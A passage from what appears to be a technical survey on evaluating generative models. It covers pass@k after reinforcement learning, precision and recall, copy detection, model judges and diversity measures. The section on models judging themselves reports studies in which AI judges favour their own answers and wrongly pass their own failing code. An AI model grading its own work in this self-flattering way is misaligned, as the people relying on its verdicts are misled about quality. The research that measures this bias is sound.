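Kruszewski and colleagues tested whether another divergence would preserve more of the base model's reach. They used the α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward divergence as α approaches 0 to the reverse divergence as α approaches 1. For a target that contains only correct outputs, each member of the family splits into two parts:

$$D_\alpha(q,p) = \frac{1 - q(S)^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + q(S)^\alpha\, D_\alpha(q_S, p)$$

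The first part depends only on the model's precision. The second compares the target with q_S, the model's distribution among its correct outputs. For the table's model that mostly gives A, errors account for 0.21 of the 0.58 total at α = 0.5, and for 10.0 of 10.3 at α = 0.99.

Their training method, α-DPG, gives every attempt the reward

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

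A wrong attempt always gets a reward of −1. At α = 0.25, a correct proof that the model produces 16 times less often than the target p(y) gets 7, while one that it produces 16 times more often than the target gets −0.88, close to the reward for a wrong attempt. At α = 0.999, both proofs get almost exactly 0, so only correctness matters, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The target depends on Z, which the method estimates from the four attempts it already makes at each problem.

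The experiment started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes Lean proofs. Training used about 10,000 theorems, and the test used 200 others with 256 attempts each. The main baseline was GRPO without a penalty (β = 0), a widely used method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. Other versions added a strong penalty (β = 0.1), a bonus for correct proofs that the model considers unlikely, or a reward based on pass@k itself. The last column shows how varied the lemmas were across a theorem's 256 proofs, measured by entropy.

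| Method | Pass@1, % | Pass@256, % | Variety of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, strong penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| GRPO, pass@k reward | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
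| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Compared with the base model, the GRPO model scored nearly 15 points higher with one attempt and 5.5 points lower with 256. On one theorem, it produced the same proof in all 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, the model improved on the base model at both one and 256 attempts, and with α = 0.999 it behaved much like GRPO.

The test has 200 theorems, so half a percentage point is one theorem. The 15-theorem gap between GRPO and α = 0.25 is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference, but the two-theorem gap between α = 0.25 and the pass@k reward is not. The large difference between the neighbouring settings α = 0.96 and α = 0.97 is probably due to chance. α = 0.96 looks like the best compromise, since it matches GRPO's precision and solves ten more theorems, but pass@256 was only 81.5% at α = 0.97. Kruszewski and colleagues tried only one model and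 one task, and they leave open whether the narrowing comes from the optimum itself or from the path that training takes.

### A theorem about the price of reweighting

Results like GRPO's have led many researchers to conclude that reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model could already do. Taken literally, this is trivially true, because a language model gives every text some probability. The dispute is about what a model can produce in a realistic number of attempts.

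Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, sets out conditions under which reweighting must make some problems harder. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that uses a checker.) In his model, all problems share a fixed list of strategies. Strategy j solves problem x with probability q_xj, and the language model uses strategy j with probability w_j. Its success rate on problem x is the weighted average of the q_xj. Training for a time τ changes the weights in proportion to

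$$w_j(\tau) \propto w_j(0)\, e^{\tau f_j}$$

where f_j is the strategy's average success over all problems.

The first assumption is that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any change in the strategy weights takes probability from at least one strategy, so every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on the problems that only that strategy solves. The second assumption is that only strategies with an average success rate below the base model's pass@1 can solve the hardest problems. Training then takes weight from all of those strategies, and the base model's pass@k must overtake the trained model's at some k.

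Suppose that strategy A always solves nine of ten problems, only strategy B solves the tenth, and the base model uses A 80% of the time. The base model's pass@1 is 0.74. At τ = 5, the trained model uses B in fewer than 1 in 200 attempts and has a pass@1 of 0.90. With three attempts, the base model scores higher than the trained model, and with 16 it scores 0.997 while the trained model scores 0.907. If an update had to keep at least half of the base model's success rate on every problem, it could raise pass@1 only to 0.82.

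The first assumption is strong. Liu shows that it is not enough for each strategy to be the best at something, because a strategy that does nearly everything well can take over the specialists' weight without making any problem harder. If the second assumption fails, some problems still become harder, but the base model does not necessarily overtake.

Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of solvable problems follows largely from his set-up, in which the list of strategies never grows and no strategy becomes more reliable. His theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that learns to carry out a strategy with fewer mistakes or combines two strategies into a new one. His only evidence from real models is one published comparison, in which a model trained with GRPO scored 14.9 points higher than the base model with one attempt and 0.8 points lower with 256. He describes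 this evidence as corroboration, not proof.

### Does training narrow or widen the range?

The dispute goes back to 2025, when Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtook their trained versions when allowed 256 attempts per problem. Others have since found the same pattern. For instance, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

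Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asked how many of these crossings are more than noise. Scores at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. He computed confidence bands that hold for all k at once, and counted a crossing only if a clear early gain was followed by a clear later loss. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on answer length, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after he corrected for the number of tests.

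Length limits can also create or hide a crossing, because base models tend to write longer answers and an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, and its trained version, DeepScaleR, did so in 12.2%. No crossing appeared at that limit, but a statistically supported one appeared at 32,000 tokens. Another base model failed to finish 78% of its attempts. Training raised its pass@128 by 38 points, but much of that gain may come from learning to stop.

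For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, allowed 32,000 tokens, and drew 128 attempts per problem:

| Trained model | Change in pass@1, points | Change in pass@128, points | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
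| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The losses for the two smaller models are real but small compared with the gains at one attempt. They are also uneven across hard problems. The base model solved two problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each, but after ProRL's training the model solved one 105 times and the other never. For both small models, 33 problems went from occasionally solved to never solved, and on these the trained model gave the same wrong answer in more than half of its attempts. Even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to nine such problems, the trained model finished only 17% of the attempts correctly.

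Yang reports that the crossings disappear when he removes these 33 problems. At 128 attempts they have to, because he has removed every problem that only the base model solved, so the base model cannot still be ahead. The repeated wrong answers are better evidence for his explanation that training reinforced an attractive mistake.

Yang also trained five versions of one small base model and gave every version up to 4,096 attempts per problem on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems behind it. The fifth version, trained to imitate reference solutions, finished 24 problems ahead of the base model. The GRPO deficits are so small that only one of the four crossings met Yang's full standard, but all four were in the same direction.

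Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the range can also grow. They address a weakness of GRPO, which gives each attempt an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts per group, this happens 92% of the time on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. In each of three rounds, the researchers found the problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

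In that experiment, as in Yang's fifth version, the model learned from solutions it had not found on its own. Both results show that post-training can widen the range, but not that a checker alone can do it. As evidence that a checker alone can widen it, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites the ProRL team's report that unusually long training led to solutions they could not get by sampling the base model. Yang's finding that ProRL trails its base model on new competition problems weakens this case but does not refute it, because ProRL's largest reported gains were on tasks where the base model had struggled from the start.

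*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model better at simpler steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model completes each one correctly half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.22. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 0.9, the model solves the problem in 35% of attempts, and pass@256 is practically 1. Whether this counts as reweighting or a new ability depends on whether one looks at the steps or the whole problem.

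The evidence suggests that, with the usual methods and amounts of training, reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve, though they sometimes lose the ability to solve a few percent of those problems. The evidence does not establish that reinforcement learning can do nothing else, since most of the careful comparisons use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Frontier models have produced proofs that no person had written, but outsiders without access to the base models cannot check whether those models would have found the same proofs.

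### Why pass@k is not recall

Kruszewski and colleagues call pass@256 "coverage", but it measures the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, not the share of each problem's correct answers that it covers. A model that always produced the same correct proof for each theorem would have a pass@1 and a pass@256 of 1. If the filtered model gave that proof 5% of the time for one theorem, the repetitive model's recall for that theorem would be 0.05.

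In their results, the two kinds of coverage usually moved together, but the model trained with the pass@k reward used more varied lemmas than the one trained with α = 0.25 while solving two fewer theorems. To measure recall within a problem, an evaluator has to compare the correct outputs with one another. For instance, the evaluator could sample correct proofs from the base model and check how many of their main ideas the trained model also uses. The checker cannot make this comparison because it returns 1 for every valid proof.

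Pass@k can also count lucky guesses as successes when the checker tests only the final answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. With four options, 16 random guesses include it 99% of the time. Lucky guesses favor the model that gives more varied answers, which is usually the base model. In Yang's controlled experiment, the base model gave 18.2 different final answers per problem on average, and the GRPO versions gave about four. Some of the base models' advantage at large k may therefore come from lucky guesses.

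One response to lucky guesses is to require valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. Tu and colleagues report that gains from reinforcement learning are often larger on these measures than on pass@k, although they warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In Lean, a model cannot pass by guessing a final answer, because the checker examines the whole proof. GRPO's loss of 11 theorems in Lean is therefore one of the few such losses that lucky guesses cannot explain.

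## Good outputs outside the reference and bad ones inside it

Precision measures quality only if outputs inside the reference are good and outputs outside it are bad. In the chatbot example, suppose that answer A is a common human mistake that permanently ruins the stripped screw, while B, C, D and E all work. E is outside the reference because nobody had thought of it. The chatbot gives A 60% of the time, and B and E 20% each. Its precision against people's answers is still 0.8, but only 40% of its answers are correct.

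If the chatbot replaced E with A, its precision would rise to 1 and its share of correct answers would fall to 0.2. If it gave nothing but E, it would always be right and have a precision of 0. The general relation is

$$\text{share of good outputs} = \text{precision} \times g_{\text{in}} + (1 - \text{precision}) \times g_{\text{out}}$$

where g_in is the share of good outputs among those inside the reference, and g_out the share among those outside it. For the chatbot, this gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. With both shares fixed, higher precision means higher quality only if g_in is larger than g_out.

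Outputs from weak models that fall outside the reference are nearly always bad. When an early GAN drew a digit unlike any that people write, the result was almost certainly a smudge. This is the best general defence of precision as a measure of quality, but it weakens as models improve, because more of their unusual outputs are good.

Precision has given mixed results even as a measure of realism in photographs, where every reference example is acceptable. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 judgments for *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, from more than 1,000 paid participants, on whether an image was real or came from one of 41 generators. The generators with high precision did not consistently fool people most often, even when precision was measured in embeddings where a version of FID agreed well with people's judgments. Clipped Density, a later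 metric, matched people's judgments better.

### A proof that no collection contained

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, with the company's model, Claude. No collection of human work contained a proof of this theorem, so a model that produced a correct one would get no credit for it in a precision score based on such a collection.

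*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a 940-page draft proof by a human author also appeared on the same day, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. An embedding that reflects style and layout would probably place this draft much closer to published mathematics than it would place the Lean code.

A defender of precision can answer that human papers were the wrong reference. The right one is the distribution of valid proofs, and Alpöge's proof lies in its support. That is true, but it leaves open how anyone could know. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

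1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

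None of these steps compares the proof with other proofs. The defender's reply keeps the premise that the reference's support is the set of acceptable outputs, but gives up the premise that evaluators can sample from it, since nobody had a valid proof of the hypothesis to use as an example. The checker does all the evaluation, and "the reference" just means whatever the checker accepts.

This does not make precision a worse measure, but recall still needs weights that no checker supplies. For example, a shortened version of the proof followed on 25 November, and validity alone cannot determine how much weight each version should get.

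Validity is also only one standard of quality. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems to help people study the argument. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. The proof is therefore an excellent output for a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not yet for one who wants to understand why. A collection of well-written human papers could still be a useful reference for outputs meant to provide that understanding.

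### Copies of the reference

A model can also get perfect scores without producing anything new. If it outputs each reference example once, every output is at the centre of a reference ball, and the ball method gives a precision and recall of 1. Scoring the model against fresh examples hardly helps, because copies of real photographs are still a sample of real photographs. If a model copied 10,000 training photographs and was scored against 10,000 others from the same source, its Coverage with k = 5 would be about 0.97, the expected value for identical distributions.

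Something like this happened in a 2020 competition to generate synthetic intensive-care records. The winning entry simply added random noise to the real patients' data. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, rescored the 16 entries and found that the winner did well on precision and recall. To expose such entries, they proposed a third score, authenticity. They describe a model as a mixture:

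$$Q = A\,Q' + (1-A)\,\delta$$

Authenticity, A, is the probability that the model produces something new, drawn from the distribution Q′. Otherwise, the model copies a training example and adds a little noise, and these noisy copies follow the distribution δ.

To estimate authenticity, one finds the training example nearest to each output. The output counts as a copy if it is closer to that example than any other training example is. Suppose the training examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 14. An output of 2.4 counts as a copy because it is 0.4 away from 2, whose nearest neighbours are 1 away. So does every other number between 1 and 4, and so does 11, because it is 3 away from 14, whose nearest neighbour is 10 away. The rule can therefore flag an output merely because it lies among the training examples or because the nearest one is an outlier. Alaa and colleagues interpret an authenticity of 0.4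 for synthetic COVID-19 records as meaning that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed, which is more than this rule can establish.

Stein and colleagues tested the authenticity score on generators trained on CIFAR-10. They searched for outputs that matched a training picture almost pixel for pixel, and found no consistent relation between how many of these copies a model produced and its authenticity score. They also replaced the training set with test pictures that the models could not have memorised, and the scores stayed nearly the same. They tentatively suggest that authenticity responds mostly to image quality, which would make sense because a realistic picture lies close to real ones whether or not the model copied it.

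An older test for copying checks whether a model's outputs lie closer to the training set than other real examples do. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that this test can miss blatant memorisation. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) shows that it can also raise false alarms. Majhi and Bagchi drew 200 training points from a Gaussian and, without using those points, drew the "model" outputs from a narrower Gaussian with the same centre. The test still reported copying with great confidence, because outputs near the centre of a distribution are close to all real examples, including the training examples.

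To address this, Majhi and Bagchi pool the training images with an equal number of real images that the model never saw, and shuffle the labels "training" and "unseen" many times. If a model has learned only the general distribution, its outputs should resemble the true training images no more than they resemble a shuffled set. They combine this with a count of outputs that nearly duplicate an image. Among 29 small generators, four copied a training image in at least a fifth of their outputs, and 24 copied essentially nothing. The new test detected all four and raised no false alarms, whereas the older one flagged 10 of the 24. The new test also found ten copies planted among 500 outputs every time.

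The amount of training data strongly affected copying. A generator trained on 200 pictures produced 401 copies in 500 outputs, reproducing 128 of the pictures. A generator of the same design trained on 50,000 pictures produced no copies in 500 outputs. The test requires the training set, so outsiders cannot run it on a model whose training data are secret. Counting near-duplicates also misses looser borrowing, such as the same layout with different details.

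Whether copying should count against precision depends on what precision is meant to measure. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, accepts that a memorised training image is realistic, since nobody could tell it from a new photograph. This argument applies to the quality of single outputs but not to coverage, because a model that copies can produce only the images it has stored. Its recall is zero by the exact definition, but estimates from samples are close to perfect. Users who care about privacy or originality need a separate test for copying.

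### Probable outputs and good ones

Precision measures only whether an output is possible under the reference. Measuring how probable the output is would not be an improvement, as Theis shows with simple examples. In one, a program simulates 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable single result is 100 heads, which is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence of 51 heads and 49 tails, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a bug. Similarly, a distribution of natural images generally gives high probability to a picture of one flat colour.

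A common refinement requires an output to have a typical probability instead of a high one. This doesn't help with fair coin flips, because every sequence of a given length is equally probable. By this test, ten tails in a row is as typical as a random-looking sequence of ten flips.

Theis argues that both methods answer the wrong question. They measure how probable an output is on the assumption that it came from the reference, whereas someone judging realism wants to know how likely it is that the output came from the reference at all. That depends on the other explanations. A run of 100 heads has a very simple one, a program that always prints heads. Theis therefore proposes a score that he calls a universal critic:

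$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x)$$

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A high U means x is unrealistic. For 1,000 heads from a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 bits. If a program of 50 bits could print them, U would be 950. An ordinary sequence of 1,000 tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so its U is close to zero. No program can compute K exactly, but the size of a compressed image file is a rough substitute. Theis cites work in which subtracting that size largely corrected image models' known tendency to give higher probability to pictures from the wrong dataset.

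Support precision counts every output in the reference's support equally, so it avoids the mistake of ranking outputs by their probability. But the support for 100 coin flips includes 100 heads, so a program that printed only that sequence would have perfect support precision. The program's lack of variety would show up in the middle of the precision-recall curve, but the curve could not be used to flag a single run of 100 heads as suspicious.

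Even a perfect test of realism would not measure quality. Theis defines realism relative to P, so a realistic student essay is one that a student might have written, including typical mistakes. An essay far better than any student's would look unrealistic. People often want generated photographs to match the reference, but they usually want essays, proofs and medical advice to be better than a typical example.

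### Rare outputs that do great harm

Precision also gives every output outside the reference the same penalty. At a precision of 0.9999, a million outputs include about 100 outside the reference. The score would be the same whether these contained spelling mistakes or lethal advice.

Suppose 1% of one medical chatbot's answers fall outside the reference, always because of a harmless misspelling. Only 0.01% of a second chatbot's answers do, but always because they give a dangerous dose. The second chatbot has the higher precision, 0.9999 against 0.99. If a dangerous dose does 1,000 times as much harm as a misspelling, the second chatbot does ten times as much harm per answer on average.

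Such failures are hard to find by sampling. A test of 10,000 answers from the second chatbot has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous dose. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million answers takes about three million answers without a failure. Precision estimates are also too coarse to reveal such failures. When Le Bronnec and colleagues changed the random set of reference texts, precision moved by about 0.02, which is 200 times the difference between 0.9999 and 1.

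Because precision classifies outputs one at a time, one could use it to discard those that fall outside the reference. Alaa and colleagues did this with synthetic COVID-19 records, removing those that scored poorly on precision or authenticity. A program trained on the remaining records was slightly better at predicting which patients would die, scoring 0.78 rather than 0.76 on a standard accuracy measure. The method suits tasks in which anything unusual is probably noise. In the example of the chatbot and its screws, it would remove E, which works, and keep A, which ruins the screw.

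Some harmful outputs are inside the reference. If the reference is a collection of web pages and 2% of it is abusive, a model that never writes abuse has a support recall of at most 0.98, while one that can write every kind of abuse in the collection can reach 1. Writing that abuse would not lower the model's precision, because the abuse matches the reference.

Removing harmful examples from the reference collection helps, because abusive outputs would then lower precision, though by no more than an equal number of misspelled ones. However, someone must be able to recognise the harmful examples, and the embedding may still place harmful outputs close to acceptable ones. Two answers that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug differ by one character and could easily fall in the same ball.

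### Judges in place of a reference

Where no checker exists, evaluators usually ask people or another language model to judge each output, and use the share accepted in place of precision. A competent judge can accept E, reject A, and penalize a dangerous dose more than a misspelling, but the results depend on how reliable the judge is.

People disagree most about literary quality. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare passages by expert writers with passages by models given only a prompt and some examples. On quality, the trained readers had a roughly eightfold preference for the human passages, while the others favoured the AI passages. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same split across earlier studies. Ordinary readers often preferred AI writing, in one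 case even to that of canonical authors, while literary experts preferred professional writers.

Ordinary and trained readers therefore accept different sets of outputs, and a model could move towards one set while moving away from the other. An average over all readers would mostly reflect how many of each kind the evaluator had recruited. The ordinary readers also barely agreed among themselves. Their Cohen's kappa for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

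Model judges are cheap enough to assess every output, and three studies from 2026 show how much their reliability varies. *SecRespond* (2026) had three models grade how AI agents responded to computer break-ins, using a detailed list of criteria, and compared their marks with a security expert's. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared nine model judges with ten physicians. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving user interfaces. The kappas were:

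| What the judges assessed | Agreement among experts | Agreement of the best model judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to break-ins | only one expert | 0.94 |
| Answers to clinical questions | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Suggestions for user interfaces | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The first figure includes partial credit for near misses, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, the judges did best on the tasks with the most concrete criteria, which are also the tasks closest to having a checker. Each physician had a reference answer as a guide for the clinical questions.

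The interface study also shows how a judge can inflate quality. Before the experimenters told GPT-5.4 to be conservative, its false positive rate was 0.43. At that rate, it would approve 43% of the suggestions from a system that made only bad ones. The clinical judges had a related weakness, as they hardly ever declined to answer. Physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, but seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of cases.

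The results are worse for creative writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most of 11 dimensions. A model judge that was not told who wrote them strongly favoured the AI stories. It gave every AI story a perfect score for originality, so those scores could not distinguish a better AI writer from a worse one.

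### Models that judge themselves

A model judge may also favour its own outputs. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. To allow for real differences in quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias.

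Without rankings by physicians, a model that places its own answer higher might be right and the other seven wrong. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) closed that gap by using programming problems with known test results. They asked each judge whether a piece of code would pass a test, then looked at the tests the code had failed. On those tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. Yet 97% of its verdicts overall were correct, so high agreement with the test results does not rule out a strong bias. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100.

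Using several judges from different companies helps. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but did not remove it. *SecRespond* found little self-preference among its three judges, perhaps because its criteria left less room for it. But a panel cannot correct mistakes its members share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies.

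An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge accepts a share t of good outputs and a share f of bad ones, and accepts a share a of all outputs, then

$$\text{share of good outputs} = \frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

If a judge accepts 90% of good outputs (t = 0.9) and 43% of bad ones (f = 0.43), an acceptance rate of 0.70 means that about 57% of the outputs are good. Self-preference complicates this estimate because f then differs between models. Suppose the judge is one of two models being compared, both produce 60% good outputs, and the judge accepts 90% of these. If it also accepts 5% of the other model's bad outputs and 20% of its own, the acceptance rates will be 0.56 for the other model and 0.62 for itself. To correct for this difference, experts would have to label a sample of outputs from each model.

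## Measuring variety when the range of good outputs is unknown

Evaluators can estimate quality without a reference by using judges and checkers, which assess outputs one at a time. Evaluators have no such substitute for coverage, because it also depends on which good outputs are missing. They usually measure variety instead, meaning how much a model's outputs differ from one another, which can be computed from the outputs alone. Variety can be high even when coverage is low, as with a program that strings random words together and produces almost nothing a reader would want.

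### Counting effective outputs

The simplest measures for text count repeated wording. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of such sequences. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word sequences, three of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.75. Self-BLEU is the average overlap in word sequences between each output and the others, so a lower value means more variety. Both measures count a paraphrase as something new.

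The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, works with any measure of similarity, including the similarity of embeddings. For n outputs, one fills an n-by-n matrix K with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λ_n, add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

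If all the outputs are identical, every entry of K is 1. One eigenvalue of K/n is then 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. If all the outputs are unrelated, K has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every eigenvalue of K/n is then 1/n, so the entropy is log n and the score is n. The score is therefore an effective number of different outputs. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38.

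When outputs fall into kinds that are identical within and unrelated between, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the shares of the kinds. The answers about the stripped screw then score as follows:

| Source of answers | Shares of the kinds | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.60 |
| First chatbot | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.59 |
| Repetitive chatbot | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 |
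| Chatbot with five useless answers | 0.2 each | 5.00 |

The repetitive chatbot had perfect support precision and recall, but the Vendi score detects its repetition without any reference data. However, the last chatbot has a higher Vendi score than all the others, including people, even though its precision and recall are both zero.

### A test with paraphrased and shuffled sentences

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tests which of 12 measures track variety in meaning. In the main task, language models wrote sets of four sentences using given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". The researchers then made some sets less varied by swapping in paraphrases, and ruined others by shuffling the words or asking for nonsense. GPT-4o rated the variety of each set. Each measure's score was the percentage of pairs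 of sets that it ranked in the same order as GPT-4o, so guessing would give 50%.

For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, three of the measures gave these results. Self-BLEU is reversed here so that higher always means more varied, and the Vendi score uses embeddings and a setting that gives extra weight to rare kinds:

| Measure | Original sentences | One sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other | Words shuffled | Agreement on sensible sets, % | Agreement on ruined sets, % |
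|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 79.5 | 63.3 | 96.8 | 73.5 | 27.6 |
| Distinct-4 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 61.7 | 65.9 |
| Vendi score | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.72 | 80.2 | 81.1 |

Shuffling the words raised Self-BLEU's estimate of variety far above its estimate for the original sentences, but barely changed the Vendi score. The Vendi score also reacted most clearly to the paraphrases, relative to its possible range of only 1 to 4 for four sentences. Measures based on embeddings generally did better than those based on wording.

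GPT-4o's ratings are a reasonable standard for sensible sentences, since they matched the choices of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time. But that comparison covered only sensible sets, so the last column depends on GPT-4o alone, which was told not to count nonsense as variety. On average, most measures, including the Vendi score, rated the shuffled sets as at least slightly more varied than the originals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should assess variety without also assessing quality.

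### Distinct answers and useful ones

*NoveltyBench*, a 2025 benchmark of 1,100 prompts, combines the two. Its developers wrote 100 of the prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs, so its counts are approximate.

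Each model answers every prompt ten times. The first score is the average number of distinct answers among the ten. The second, utility, models a user who looks at one answer after another and asks for the next with probability p:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Here u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, as estimated by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The factor n_i is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one.

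With the benchmark's setting of p = 0.8, a model that gives the same perfect answer ten times has a utility of 2.2, while one that gives ten different answers of quality 3 has a utility of 3. At p = 0.5, where users lose interest sooner, the first model's utility rises to 5.0 and the second's stays at 3. The ranking therefore depends on a guess about how many answers people want to see.

The table shows some of the 20 models tested:

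| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, gave the most distinct answers, but many were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of the 20 models. For 100 of the prompts, the benchmark also includes eight human answers each, written by its developers. Even this small group from one institution gave more varied answers than most of the models.

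A perfect score of ten distinct answers is not always the right target. For example, one prompt asks the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, and ten rolls of a fair die give only about eight different numbers on average.

### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of answers' embeddings instead of sorting the answers into kinds. Similarity within each model was usually above 0.8. Across 25 models, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

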